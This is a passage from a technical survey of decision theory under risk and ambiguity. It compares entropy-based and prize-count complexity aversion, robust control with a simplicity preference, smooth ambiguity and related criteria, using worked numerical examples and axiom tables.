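### Counting prizes or measuring their distance

Indira Puri (2025) uses a simpler measure of complexity, the number of distinct prizes. An agent of this kind values a lottery at

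V(P) = Σₓ P(x)u(x) − κ(n),

where n is the number of possible prizes and κ never falls as n rises. Puri's axioms include independence for lotteries with the same set of prizes. Dong and Mononen give a counterexample to the published theorem, in which preferences satisfy the stated axioms but have no representation of this form. They then derive the formula from other axioms.

A new prize with a chance of one in a million adds almost nothing to entropy, but it adds as much to κ(n) as a new prize with a chance of one in three. Dong and Mononen apply this difference to insurance deductibles. If the deductible falls to the level of one possible loss, that loss and all larger ones leave the customer with the same wealth, so two branches merge. If each branch has probability 0.1, the merger reduces entropy by 0.139. If the probabilities are 0.19 and 0.01, it reduces entropy by only 0.040. With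 κ(n), which depends only on the number of prizes, the customer gains the same amount in both cases.

Entropy and the number of prizes do not depend on how far apart the prizes are. Principi (2026), in *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity*, compares three lotteries. The first gives even chances of winning or losing 100 dollars, the second gives even chances of winning or losing one cent, and the third has a hundred equally likely payoffs between −50 and +50 cents. By either measure, the third is the most complex and the other two are equally complex. Principi measures complexity by the average distance from the single payoff that best summarises the lottery, which gives 100 dollars for the first, one cent for the second and about 25 cents for the third.

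### Evidence on splitting

The lottery at the start of this section comes from an experiment that Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger published in 2020. They split the 60% chance of 20 dollars into 30% chances of 20 − ε and 20 + ε, with ε equal to 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 dollars. Dong and Mononen report that raising ε from 0 to 0.5 reduced the average certainty equivalent (the sure amount that people found as good as the lottery) by 0.47 dollars, with a standard error of 0.11. The certainty equivalent levelled off as ε rose further. With the utility curvature that Bernheim and Sprenger estimated, risk aversion explains less than one cent of the drop.

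Entropy and the number of prizes both predict the observed jump followed by a plateau. This pattern counts against measuring complexity by the dollar distance between prizes. On that measure, complexity rises by 0.2ε in this experiment, so the effect at 3 dollars should be six times the effect at 0.5.

The experiment does less to distinguish the other measures. If utility equals money, fitting the drop of 0.47 requires μ = −1.13 dollars in the entropy form and r ≈ 1.06 in the power form. The table shows what each fitted model would predict if the experimenters instead split the 40% chance of 30 dollars in the same lottery.

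| Model | Loss from splitting the 60% chance of 20 | Loss from splitting the 40% chance of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy cost | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Power weighting | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Number of prizes | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Bernheim and Sprenger found a smaller effect when they split the high prize. This favours entropy-modified expected utility if the high prize was also the less likely one, but noise of the size they report could hide or create a difference of 0.16.

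They also described the unsplit lottery as two separate 30% chances of exactly 20 dollars. People valued it essentially as before, so the new prize mattered rather than the extra line in the description. But in other experiments, reported in *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, splitting the outcomes eliminated the paradox. The split format fits Rommeswinkel's approach, which counts identical prizes on separate branches separately. When all four Allais lotteries are written with branches of 10%, 1% and 89%, they have the same entropy, so only expected utility can decide between them. Mononen's criterion depends only on each prize's total probability, so it cannot explain why the paradox disappears if the lotteries themselves stay the same.

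Careless answers do not seem to explain the effects of splitting. In *Testing Independence Conditions in the Presence of Errors and Splitting Effects*, Birnbaum, Schneider and Schmidt had people make the same choices repeatedly to estimate how often people err. Splitting effects remained significant after correcting for these errors.

Puri's own experiments test the effect of the number of prizes. According to the abstract of a talk in Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Social Sciences Seminar*, participants satisfied the axiom that characterises the theory, and their aversion to complexity varied with cognitive ability. Puri also found that standard methods of estimating risk aversion conflate it with complexity aversion. An agent who turns down a five-prize lottery may dislike the risk or the number of prizes, but a method that assumes expected utility attributes the refusal entirely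 to risk.

Complexity may not be the whole explanation either. In *Simplicity and Probability Weighting in Choice under Risk*, Fudenberg and Puri found that a model with both probability weighting and a complexity cost based on the number of prizes predicts choices well, and concluded that both matter. Oprea (2024) challenged the distinction between them by finding the usual anomalies in tasks that resembled lotteries but involved no risk. Wakker (2025) replied that complexity helps to explain probability weighting but does not replace it. Mononen's theorem cannot settle this dispute because it allows either an entropy cost or weighted probabilities, but not both.

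### Choosing a dominated lottery

An agent with an entropy cost sometimes refuses a lottery that cannot pay less than the alternative. With μ = −1.13 dollars, as fitted above, she values a coin toss between 20.50 and 21 dollars at 20.75 − 0.78 = 19.97 dollars, so she prefers 20 dollars for certain even though both outcomes of the toss pay more. This violates first-order stochastic dominance, the requirement that raising some prizes, or moving probability from worse prizes to better ones, never makes a lottery worse.

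A different weight would not solve the problem. Mononen shows in *Expected Utility Without Linearity* that an agent maximises expected utility if she respects dominance everywhere and cancels common outcomes when she compares lotteries with the same list of probabilities. The entropy form does respect dominance between lotteries with the same list of probabilities, because their entropies are equal.

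Some evidence suggests that people do make dominated choices. The Caltech abstract reports that violations became more frequent as complexity rose, and that investors chose simple binary options that were dominated under standard preferences. But people may make these choices because they fail to notice the dominance. The entropy formula implies that an agent would refuse the coin toss even when it could see both options clearly, and I expect few people would do that.

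Principi's measure can avoid the problem, because the penalty shrinks as the prizes get closer together. If utility equals money and the agent subtracts λ′ times the average distance in dollars, she respects dominance as long as λ′ is between 0 and 1. At λ′ = 1 she values the coin toss at 20.50 dollars and accepts it. But the penalty no longer jumps when a prize splits, and the entropy form was meant to capture that jump.

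### Known odds and unknown odds

Mononen's agent always knows the probabilities, so the theorem has no direct implications for ambiguity aversion. To apply the criterion to Ellsberg's urns, we have to give the agent a subjective probability for each colour and treat those probabilities as known.

If she thinks red and black are equally likely in the unknown urn, a bet on either colour has the same entropy as a bet on the known urn, which is half red. With μ = −0.1, all of these bets are worth 0.5 − 0.069 = 0.431, so she has no reason to prefer the known urn.

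Other beliefs don't help. Let p be her probability of red in the unknown urn. To prefer the known urn for both colours, she needs

0.5 + μ ln 2 > p + μH(p) and 0.5 + μ ln 2 > 1 − p + μH(p).

Adding the two inequalities gives μ ln 2 > μH(p). If μ is negative, as it is for a complexity-averse agent, H(p) would have to exceed ln 2, which is the maximum entropy for two outcomes. So a complexity-averse agent can never make the majority's choices between the two urns.

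The three-colour urn allows an odd exception. If the agent thinks that 31 of the 90 balls are black and 29 are yellow, and μ = −2, she prefers the bet on red to the bet on black, and the bet on black or yellow to the bet on red or yellow, as most of Ellsberg's respondents did. But she would make the same choices if she had counted the balls and knew these numbers. She avoids black because 31 in 90 is closer to even odds than 30 in 90, and so has higher entropy, which she dislikes enough to prefer the smaller chance of winning. The model can produce these choices this way only if μ is below about −1.44 times the utility of the prize. The value fitted to Bernheim and Sprenger's data is about −0.04 times their top prize.

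An entropy cost also conflicts with Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion axiom. If two different prizes each have utility 0.5, an agent with this cost values a coin toss between them at only 0.431. She dislikes the mixture because it adds a possible outcome, even though every probability is known. Maxmin and variational agents would be indifferent between the toss and either prize.

### When the entropy term cancels

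The subjective version in Fudenberg and Mudekereza takes the entropy of the outcome the agent observes, such as the colour of the ball, and not of the prize she receives. This changes the result. If every act faces the same distribution q over outcomes, then

V(f) = E_q[u(f)] + μH(q),

and the last term is the same for every act. The agent ranks acts by expected utility, whatever the sign or size of μ. For example, let red have probability 0.5 and μ be −0.1. The red bet is worth 0.431 and a sure utility of 0.48 is worth 0.411, so she takes the bet. If the entropy were that of the prizes, the sure 0.48 would carry no cost and she would take it instead.

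The entropy term matters only when the agent's action changes the distribution, as when she chooses which urn to draw from. Suppose she averages over structured models, as in average robust control, but has no fear of misspecification. Her two models of the unknown urn, 30% and 70% red, each have an entropy of 0.611, while her single model of the known urn, 50% red, has an entropy of 0.693. With μ = −0.1, a bet on the unknown urn is worth 0.439 and a bet on the known urn 0.431. She prefers the unknown urn for both colours because each of her models of it makes the draw more predictable than a fair one. With μ = +0.1 she prefers the known urn for both colours, as most people do, but only because she likes unpredictable draws.

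A cost that depends on the act is more flexible. *Complexity Aversion* (2024) attaches a complexity cost to each act and subtracts it from subjective expected utility. The general form in Luce and colleagues is similarly flexible because its extra term depends on the events. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, bets I and IV both depend on whether the ball is red, which has known odds. Bets II and III both depend on whether it is black, which has unknown odds. If all three colours have a subjective weight of ⅓, a higher term for the division into red and not red is enough to produce the majority's choices. Shannon entropy is the same for both divisions, since each has weights of ⅓ and ⅔, so the difference has to come from the agent's attitude to the events themselves, which amounts to ambiguity aversion.

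Complexity and ambiguity may still be connected psychologically. Principi cites experiments by Geoffroy de Clippel and colleagues (2025) in which people undervalued complex options and were cautious in complex problems, as if complexity had created "internal ambiguity". Someone who cannot work out what a forty-prize lottery is worth may treat its value as unknown, even if she knows every probability. Experimenters could separate the two motives by independently varying the number of prizes and what people know about the odds. An entropy cost predicts a lower value for the split lottery whether or not people know the odds, whereas ambiguity aversion predicts a lower value for the unknown urn even when a bet has only two prizes.

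## Can robustness and a preference for simplicity be joined in one criterion?

An agent who distrusts her models guards against other probabilities that would make an act turn out badly. Average robust control penalises such a probability only for being far from a model. It makes no difference whether the agent fears one clear disaster or a wide scatter of possible misfortunes. Fudenberg and Mudekereza combine this fear with a preference for simplicity by adding a multiple of Shannon entropy to the inner minimisation:

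V(f) = Σ_q π(q) v(f; q), where v(f; q) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + R(p‖q)/λ + μH(p) }.

When μ is positive, Nature, the imagined opponent who picks p, also incurs a penalty for picking a spread-out distribution. The agent therefore fears distributions that are both plausible and easy to describe, which Fudenberg and Mudekereza compare to Occam's razor. The penalty applies to p and not to the structured models, which can be arbitrarily complicated. One can also read μ as the Lagrange multiplier on an upper limit on the entropy of p.

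### The worst case in closed form

Both entropies contain the sum Σ p ln p, with opposite signs, so they partly cancel:

R(p‖q)/λ + μH(p) = (1/λ − μ) Σ p(y) ln p(y) − (1/λ) Σ p(y) ln q(y).

Let κ = 1/λ − μ. (This κ has nothing to do with the second strength of concern in Hansen and Sargent's rule.) If κ is positive, the expression to be minimised is strictly convex in p and has a single minimum, at which

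κ ln p(y) = (1/λ) ln q(y) − u(f(y)) + a constant.

Dividing by κ and taking exponentials gives the worst-case distribution,

p\*(y) = q(y)^β exp(−u(f(y))/κ) / Z, with β = 1/(λκ) = 1/(1 − λμ),

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The act's value around q is −κ ln Z.

Compared with the multiplier formula, a positive μ lowers κ below 1/λ, so differences in utility tilt the probabilities more strongly towards bad outcomes. It also raises β above 1, which gives extra weight to outcomes that are already likely under the model. When μ = 0, the formula reduces to the multiplier rule.

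Suppose an act pays 1 on success and 0 on failure, the model gives success a probability of 0.7, and λ = 1. The worst-case probability of success is 0.473 at μ = −0.4, when Nature prefers spread-out distributions, 0.462 at μ = 0, and 0.437 at μ = 0.4. Fudenberg and Mudekereza prove that the entropy of the worst case falls as μ rises unless utility is linear in ln q.

They also describe the more concentrated distribution as more pessimistic, which is true here but not in general. If the model gives success a probability of 0.8, increasing μ from 0 to 0.4 raises the worst-case probability of success from 0.595 to 0.656. This happens because the simplest story is then that the act succeeds, and the effect of the larger exponent β outweighs the stronger tilt towards failure.

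A small increase in μ raises v(f; q) at a rate equal to the entropy of p\*, so a stronger preference for simplicity never lowers an act's value. It affects choices only because some acts gain more than others, and acts with the most spread-out worst cases gain the most.

### From robust control to a single outcome

Fudenberg and Mudekereza classify the resulting preferences by the size of μ, in a setting where every act is a bet on the same outcomes and so faces the same models.

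If μ is below 1/λ, the agent follows average robust control with different inputs. Let q̃ be the distribution proportional to q^β. Then

R(p‖q)/λ + μH(p) = κR(p‖q̃) − κ ln Σ q(y)^β.

The last term doesn't depend on p or on the act, so it cannot affect her ranking. She chooses as if her models were the transformed ones and her strength of concern were 1/κ. For example, at λ = 1 and μ = 0.4, a model with a 70% chance of success becomes one with 80.4%, and the strength of concern becomes 1.67. An observer cannot tell from her choices alone whether she likes simplicity or just has the transformed models and a λ equal to 1/κ.

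If μ is at least 1/λ, κ is zero or negative and the minimum lies at a distribution that puts all its weight on one outcome. Such a distribution has no entropy, so μ drops out:

v(f; q) = min over y of { u(f(y)) + (1/λ) ln(1/q(y)) }, taken over the outcomes that q allows.

The agent judges the act by one outcome per model, and increasing μ further changes nothing. Her preferences are still variational but no longer fit average robust control.

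Fudenberg and Mudekereza link this extreme case to "probability neglect", the tendency to respond to how bad an outcome is rather than how likely it is. That fits if the model makes all outcomes equally likely, because Nature then picks the worst one. Otherwise the term ln(1/q(y)) raises the value of unlikely outcomes, sometimes so much that Nature avoids a bad one. Suppose a bet pays 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, with λ = 1. Winning gives 1 + ln(1/0.8) ≈ 1.22 and losing gives ln(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61, so Nature picks winning. A sure utility of 1 also gives 1.22. The agent is therefore indifferent between the bet and a sure prize, because she neglects the chance of losing.

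### Whose entropy, and with which sign?

When λ goes to zero with μ fixed, Nature can no longer move away from the model, and the value becomes

V(f) = Σ_q π(q) { E_q[u(f)] + μH(q) }.

This is the subjective version of Mononen's criterion, which reduces to subjective expected utility unless the models differ between actions.

A positive μ adds a bonus for entropy here, whereas a complexity-averse agent in Mononen's theory subtracts a penalty for it. The bonus arises because penalizing Nature for complicated stories protects the agent, and once her fear has gone, only the bonus remains. A negative μ would restore Mononen's penalty in that limit, but whenever λ is positive it makes Nature favour complicated stories, which Fudenberg and Mudekereza call complexity love. So no single value of μ makes the agent averse to complexity in both senses.

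One of the paper's proofs shows that the entropy bonus can lead to odd choices. In one case covered by the proof, μ = 0.4 and the agent's model is correct. A safe action always pays 1 but has two possible outcomes, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. A risky action pays 1 or 0.8 on a fair coin toss. The safe action is worth 1 + 0.4 × 0.325 ≈ 1.130 and the risky one 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.693 ≈ 1.177. The agent therefore takes the risky action, although it never pays more than the safe one and pays less half the time.

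Fudenberg and Mudekereza use the result to argue that the preference for simplicity should fade along with the fear of misspecification. In their model of learning, they therefore set μ = μ̄λ for a fixed μ̄, so both terms disappear if one of the agent's models turns out to be right.

### The safe arm and its coin

Their main example is a choice between two actions, or "arms". Under the agent's only model, the risky arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The safe arm always pays 7/12 ≈ 0.583. As before, λ = 1.

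At μ = 0 the risky arm is worth 0.584 and the safe arm 0.583, so the agent prefers the risky one. At μ = 0.4 they are worth about 0.860 and 0.861, so she prefers the safe one. The ranking changes at μ ≈ 0.24. Fudenberg and Mudekereza conclude that complexity aversion makes the agent more inclined to choose the safe arm, because the risky arm has a simple disaster story and the safe arm has none.

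The safe action's extra 0.277 is the entropy penalty for a fair coin, μ ln 2 = 0.4 × 0.693, and has little to do with safety. Each action in the example produces a "good" or a "bad" outcome, even the safe action, whose two outcomes have the same payoff and equal probability. Distorting those probabilities would not hurt the agent, so Nature leaves them unchanged and incurs the full penalty, which is added to the safe action's value.

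The coin doesn't have to be fair, because nobody's payoff depends on it. The table keeps μ at 0.4 and changes only the probabilities of the safe arm's two outcomes.

| Probabilities of the safe arm's outcomes | Safe arm | Risky arm | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.861 | 0.860 | Safe |
| 0.7 and 0.3, as for the risky arm | 0.809 | 0.860 | Risky |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.593 | 0.860 | Risky |

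So the agent values the same guaranteed payoff at 0.861 or 0.593, depending on a coin that she has no reason to care about. If two safe arms both paid 7/12, she would prefer the one with the fairer coin.

Even with a fair coin, raising μ shifts the comparison by at most 0.073, so no preference for simplicity can make the agent choose a safe payoff below about 0.511. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, used a safe payoff of 0.4, at which the agent prefers the risky arm for every μ.

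### When both acts face the same model

The natural way to remove the coin's influence is to let the same draw determine the outcomes of both actions, as the representation theorem also assumes. For example, an agent either bets on a ball from an urn or takes a sure payment, and the ball is drawn in either case. We can then ask what sure utility is as good as the bet.

| Model of the draw | μ = 0 | μ = 0.4 | μ of 1 or more |
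|---|---|---|---|
| 30% success | 0.210 | 0.104 | 0 |
| 50% success | 0.380 | 0.312 | 0 |
| 70% success | 0.584 | 0.634 | 0.847 |
| 80% success | 0.705 | 0.803 | 1 |
| 30% and 70%, equally weighted | 0.397 | 0.369 | 0.424 |

For the 70% model in the example, the preference for simplicity now makes the bet more attractive. The bet's sure equivalent rises from 0.584 to 0.634, and for large μ it exceeds the bet's expected utility of 0.7. For the 30% and 50% models, the preference for simplicity makes the bet less attractive.

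Whether μ makes the bet more or less attractive relative to a sure payment depends on whether pessimism makes the model more or less spread out. Under the 70% model, the worst case at μ = 0 lowers the success probability to 0.462 and raises the entropy from 0.611 to 0.690, so the bet gains more from μ than a sure payment does. Under the 30% model, the worst case lowers the success probability to 0.136 and the entropy to 0.398, so the bet gains less. With a prize of 1 and λ = 1, the dividing line is a success probability of about 0.622 under the model. Above it, any μ between 0 and 1 makes the bet more attractive relative to a sure payment.

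The claim that simplicity favours safety is therefore too general. It can hold for an unpromising bet, or for a safe option whose irrelevant outcomes are unpredictable, but it fails in the main example when both actions depend on the same draw. In the abstract of the June 2026 revision, Fudenberg and Mudekereza write more carefully that complexity aversion favours actions "whose adverse scenarios are harder to summarize", and they no longer mention safety. This wording matches the mathematics, with the qualification that a safe action's "adverse scenario" can consist of harmless outcomes.

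### Ending policy cycles

The theorem about learning concerns cycles that can arise when λ depends on how well an agent's models fit the data. In the example, a central bank in a small open economy keeps switching between a safe fixed exchange rate and a risky managed float.

Fudenberg and Mudekereza prove that a strong enough preference for simplicity can end such cycles by making the agent choose the safe arm in the long run. The result needs two substantive assumptions.

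- In any long-run equilibrium in which the agent uses the risky arm, λ lies between two fixed positive bounds.
- There is an *entropy gap*. Once μ̄ is above some level, whenever the agent finds the risky arm at least as good as the safe one, the safe arm's worst case has more entropy than the risky arm's, by at least a fixed amount.

Each increase in μ̄ adds more to the safe arm's value than to the risky arm's. Because of the entropy gap, the risky arm's lead shrinks at some minimum rate, so a large enough μ̄ eliminates that lead for every belief and every λ within the bounds. No equilibrium can then include the risky arm, and the cycles stop because long-run behaviour must match some equilibrium.

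But μ̄ must stay below 1/λ̄², where λ̄ is the upper bound on λ, to keep κ positive. If no μ̄ below that limit is large enough to eliminate the risky arm's lead, the theorem holds vacuously, as stated in the proof. This happens in the safe-or-risky example when λ = 1 and the safe payoff is 0.4. The risky arm starts 0.184 ahead, and raising μ̄ towards its limit of 1 shifts the comparison by at most 0.073.

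The entropy gap also depends on the probabilities of the safe arm's coin. At λ = 1 and μ̄ = 0, the safe arm's worst case has an entropy of 0.693 if the coin is fair, just above the risky arm's 0.690. If the coin's probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the safe arm's entropy is 0.056 and the gap has the wrong sign. Fudenberg and Mudekereza say that without the assumption, cycles can continue even for large μ̄.

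The gap also arises in a case where both actions face the same model. An investor puts everything into either a risk-free asset or a risky one for two periods, and the risky return is high or low in each. The model is symmetric between high and low returns, so two high returns are as likely as two low ones. However much μ̄ overweights the likely histories, it gives these two equal probability, and the safe plan's worst case keeps an entropy of at least ln 2. The risky plan's worst case concentrates on two low returns, provided the loss from them is large enough. This case supports the assumption better than the fair coin does, but the proof relies on the symmetry. If two high returns were the most likely history, a strong preference for simplicity would concentrate the safe plan's worst case on that single history.

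Before any cycle ends, a stronger preference for simplicity can make the agent demand more evidence in favour of a risky arm. Suppose she has models with 30% and 70% success, λ = 1, and a safe payoff of 0.4 with a fair coin. At μ = 0 she takes the risky arm once her weight on the 70% model exceeds 0.507. At μ = 0.4 the weight has to exceed 0.656, or 0.559 if one draw determines the outcomes of both actions. With several risky arms, those with the most concentrated worst cases lose value relative to the safe arm fastest as this preference strengthens. Even when no arm is safe, she can stop choosing one of them entirely.

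Fudenberg and Mudekereza show that ending the cycles raises the agent's long-run payoff if the safe arm has the higher true average payoff. But under the theorem, she chooses the safe arm even when the risky arm is better, and stability then lowers her payoff. If the risky arm truly averages 0.6 and the safe one 0.5, an agent who cycles evenly between them averages 0.55, while one who stays with the safe arm because she prefers simplicity averages 0.5.

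The theorem also holds if Shannon entropy is replaced by another measure that sums a strictly concave function of each probability, as long as the function doesn't curve too sharply. However, these other measures lack the closed form.

### Home bias

Investors hold more domestic assets than is optimal for diversification, a pattern economists call home bias. Fudenberg and Mudekereza explain it by how the agent divides possible losses among scenarios. A domestic and a foreign asset each pay 1 in good times and 0 in bad times, with the same total probability of a loss. Domestic losses are spread evenly over several scenarios, while foreign losses come mostly from one crisis. At μ = 0 the agent values the two assets equally, because only the total probability of a loss matters. For any μ between 0 and 1/λ she prefers the domestic asset, because a foreign crisis is a simpler explanation than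 a list of domestic troubles.

For example, suppose each asset has a 0.2 probability of loss. The domestic asset has four loss scenarios with probability 0.05 each, and the foreign asset has one with probability 0.17 and three with probability 0.01 each. With λ = 1 and μ = 0.4, the domestic asset is worth 0.093 more than the foreign asset.

The March 2026 version overstates how large the effect can be. It gives the difference in value as μ ln N when all foreign losses come from one of N scenarios, so the bias would grow without bound as N rises. But this formula omits the good outcome's contribution to Z. In the example, the limit is 0.140, whereas μ ln N would be 0.555, and dividing the domestic losses more finely never raises the limit above 0.253.

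Home bias persists when both assets are evaluated under the same model, unlike the preference for the safe arm. Suppose there is one foreign crisis with probability 0.2, four domestic ones with probability 0.05 each, and a 0.6 chance that neither asset loses. At μ = 0.4, the foreign loss has a probability of about 0.13 under the transformed model, and the domestic losses have a combined probability of only 0.05. The agent values the foreign asset at a sure 0.732 and the domestic one at a sure 0.879. Without a preference for simplicity, she would value each at 0.705, so the preference makes both assets more attractive to her, especially the domestic one.

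The explanation depends on investors seeing foreign losses as more concentrated than domestic ones. An investor might well distinguish many kinds of crisis at home but only one abroad. If she instead distinguishes one kind at home and many abroad, the same formula makes her prefer foreign assets.

### Gabaix's dread

Xavier Gabaix's preliminary draft *A Theory of Complexity Aversion* (2025) describes a different kind of complexity aversion, in which people know they are probably making a mistake and feel "dread" about it. The dread lowers their utility in proportion to the size of the expected error. Thinking harder reduces the dread, but someone who doesn't think at all still feels it, so the loss of utility does not come from thinking itself.

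The proportionality matters because Gabaix wants to explain why contracts and prices are often completely simple, for instance why most loans are not indexed to inflation at all. The benefit of a small first step towards indexation is proportional to the size of the step. A penalty on the square of the error would be negligible for such a step, so people would always index a little, whereas a penalty proportional to the error itself can outweigh the benefit from the start. Gabaix expects standard ambiguity aversion to behave like the squared penalty. The multiplier rule behaves this way around a sure payoff, because its deduction for small stakes is proportional to the variance.

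In the example that Fudenberg and Mudekereza take from this draft, the agent chooses a degree of indexation

b = max(b_r − k, 0) / (2 − m),

where b_r is the rational degree, k the strength of dread and m her attention, between 0 and 1. With b_r = 1 and m = 0.5, she chooses 0.67 without dread, 0.4 if k = 0.4, and no indexation if k is 1 or more.

They obtain the same rule from their own criterion when μ is at least 1/λ. They add two equally likely scenarios, "mistake" and "no mistake", and the agent loses 2k|b| if the mistake occurs. Nature then assigns probability 1 to the mistake, so the agent subtracts the full 2k|b|.

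This shows that the two models are compatible, but it doesn't explain dread. The loss is proportional because the assumed loss from a mistake is already proportional, not because of the criterion. An expected-utility maximiser who assigned the mistake a probability of ½ and a loss of 4k|b| would choose the same b.

Fudenberg and Mudekereza add that for μ below 1/λ the agent would make many small adjustments instead of choosing exactly zero. Their formula does not quite imply this. At b = 0 the worst-case probability of a mistake is still ½, so the penalty on a first small step is k per unit instead of 2k. The agent therefore still chooses no indexation whenever b_r is at most k/2, compared with k in the extreme case.

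## Which criterion contains which, and how do they rank the same bets?

An agent who follows average robust control doubts each of her models but trusts the weights π that she gives them. The smooth ambiguity model describes the opposite agent, who trusts each model but is uneasy about not knowing which one is right. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, rank acts by

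V(f) = Σ_q π(q) φ(E_q[u(f)]),

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is linear, this is subjective expected utility. If φ is concave, the agent dislikes acts whose expected utility varies from model to model.

In the working paper of the same title, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) derive the formula from three assumptions. First, the agent maximises expected utility with utility function u when she knows the odds. Second, she maximises expected utility when she bets on which model is right, but possibly with a different utility function v. Third, she is indifferent between any act and a bet on the models that pays, for each model, the sure amount she would accept in place of the act if that model were right. The function φ converts u into v, so a concave φ means that she is more cautious about bets on models than about lotteries. For example, a manager may think there is a 20% chance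 that one expert is the best informed, yet trust that number less than a 20% chance in a lottery.

The smooth model's formula separates the agent's beliefs (π) from her attitude toward ambiguity (φ). Suppose an economist wants to know how a contract would change if the worker became more ambiguity averse than the employer while both kept the same information. In the smooth model, the economist makes the worker's φ more concave and leaves π unchanged. Under maxmin, the economist would have to enlarge the worker's set of priors, and the theory doesn't specify which enlargement leaves the information unchanged.

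With φ(x) = −exp(−κx) and κ = 1, an agent who gives equal weight to models of 30% and 70% red finds the bet on red as good as a sure utility of 0.480. On Ellsberg's three-colour urn, with equal weight on the all-yellow and all-black models, the same agent prefers bet I to II and IV to III. Most of Ellsberg's respondents made these choices, which average robust control cannot reproduce.

### The axioms side by side

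In the table, "yes" means that every agent who follows the criterion obeys the axiom, and "no" means that some do not. The robust rule, which Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derived, takes the lowest multiplier value across the structured models.

| Criterion | Full independence | Certainty independence | Weak certainty independence | Uncertainty aversion | Sure-thing principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
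| Subjective expected utility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Everywhere |
| Maxmin expected utility | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Variational preferences | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Multiplier preferences | No | No | Yes | Yes | Everywhere |
| Average robust control | No | No | Yes | Yes | Only within and between models |
| Robust rule | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Smooth ambiguity, φ concave | No | No | Only if φ is exponential or linear | Yes | Only within and between models |
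| Entropy-modified expected utility, μ < 0 | No | No | No | No | Does not apply |

The smooth model and average robust control have the same entry in the last column because both add up one term per model and are additive across outcomes once the model is fixed. Within a model, the smooth agent satisfies full independence, while the average robust control agent is a multiplier agent and satisfies only weak certainty independence.

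Entropy-modified expected utility stands apart from the rest. Weak certainty independence implies ordinary independence among lotteries with known odds, and the entropy term breaks that whenever μ is not zero. The criterion therefore shares only expected utility with the variational family. (The joint criterion of Fudenberg and Mudekereza applies the entropy term to Nature's distribution instead, and for moderate μ it stays within average robust control when all acts face the same models.)

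### What Nature may change

A single cost function generates most of these criteria. It uses the earlier split of relative entropy into changes to the weights and changes within the models. As before, p is a joint distribution of the model and the outcome, with weights m(q) and outcome probabilities p_q(ω). The agent's reference r uses her own weights and models. The split is the chain rule for relative entropy, and it holds because the log ratio of p to r is the sum ln(m(q)/π(q)) + ln(p_q(ω)/q(ω)). We can charge for the two parts separately:

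c(p) = A × R(m‖π) + B × Σ_q m(q) R(p_q‖q).

An infinite A or B forbids that kind of change, and a zero makes it free.

Average robust control has A = ∞ and B = 1/λ. Nature must keep m equal to π, so the agent values an act at the minimum of

Σ_q π(q) { E_{p_q}[u(f)] + R(p_q‖q)/λ }.

Nature can choose each p_q independently, so the minimum of the sum is the sum of the minima, which is the average robust control formula. Since c is convex, lower semicontinuous and zero at r, the preferences are variational. Lanzani proves this differently, by showing that each multiplier value is concave in the act's utilities and rises by k when every utility rises by k, and that averaging preserves both properties. Lanzani's proof also shows that the average model is the only probability with zero cost.

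The table below includes the other choices of A and B. Its numbers are the values of the red bet when the prize is 1, with λ = 1 wherever there is a penalty.

| Weights on models | Models fixed (B = ∞) | Models changeable at a cost (B = 1/λ) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed (A = ∞) | Subjective expected utility, 0.5 | Average robust control, 0.397 |
| Changeable at a cost (A = 1/λ) | Smooth ambiguity with exponential φ, 0.480 | Multiplier rule around the average model, 0.380 |
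| Free (A = 0) | Maxmin over the models, 0.3 | Robust rule, 0.210 |

In the bottom row, Nature puts all the weight on whichever model is worst for the act. Moving down or to the right gives Nature more freedom, so the value of an act falls or stays the same. With the same u, λ, models and weights, every act is therefore worth at least as much under average robust control as under the multiplier rule, and at least as much under the multiplier rule as under the robust rule. Maxmin has no fixed place in this order.

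The smooth agent deducts 0.020 from 0.5, which is half of the 0.04 of the bet's variance that comes from disagreement between the models. Average robust control deducts 0.103, close to half of the 0.21 variance within each model.

### Doubting the weights over short periods

Hansen and Miao compare two of these cells. In their first problem, Nature may distort the whole joint distribution, which gives the multiplier rule. Utility depends only on the outcome, so the worst case changes the probability of each outcome but not the probability of each model given the outcome. After a red ball, for example, the 70% model has probability 0.7 under both the reference and the worst case. In their second problem, Nature may distort only the prior, which gives the smooth criterion with an exponential φ. One reason they give for leaving the models undistorted is that doubts about how to weight many models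 already cover many doubts about the models themselves.

When the agent evaluates her position more often, the total deduction for doubts about the weights shrinks, but the total deduction for doubts about the models does not. Suppose an investment adds utility with a mean of 0.3 or 0.7 a year, depending on the model, and a variance of 0.21 a year within each model. With λ = 1, a yearly evaluation deducts about 0.105 for doubts about the models and 0.02 for doubts about the weights. Over a hundredth of a year, the variance within each model falls to a hundredth of its yearly size, but the variance between models falls to a ten-thousandth, because it depends on the square of a difference in means. A hundred of these short evaluations therefore still deduct about 0.105 in total for doubts about the models, but only 0.0002 for doubts about the weights.

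Hansen and Miao therefore let the strength of the doubts about weights grow as the period shortens, in inverse proportion to its length. They admit that this looks ad hoc at first but deny that it amounts to infinite ambiguity aversion. Similarly, a discount factor approaches one as the period shortens, yet the agent remains just as impatient per year. They also complain more broadly that axioms offer little guidance on carrying a parameter from one setting to another. For example, a κ measured with urn bets may not be right for an investor who trades every day.

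### Containments and their limits

Every criterion in the axiom table except the last has subjective expected utility as a special case. The last reduces to it at μ = 0. When there is only one structured model, average robust control and the robust rule both reduce to multiplier preferences. The robust rule is variational, like maxmin, because a minimum of concave functions is concave and rises by k when every utility rises by k.

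Average robust control and maxmin overlap only in expected utility. Under average robust control, an act's value per unit of stakes approaches its expected utility under the average model as the stakes shrink towards zero, because the deduction from expected utility shrinks with the square of the stakes. Certainty independence, which maxmin satisfies, requires the value per unit to be the same at all stakes. An agent who follows average robust control and satisfies certainty independence must therefore value every act at its expected utility.

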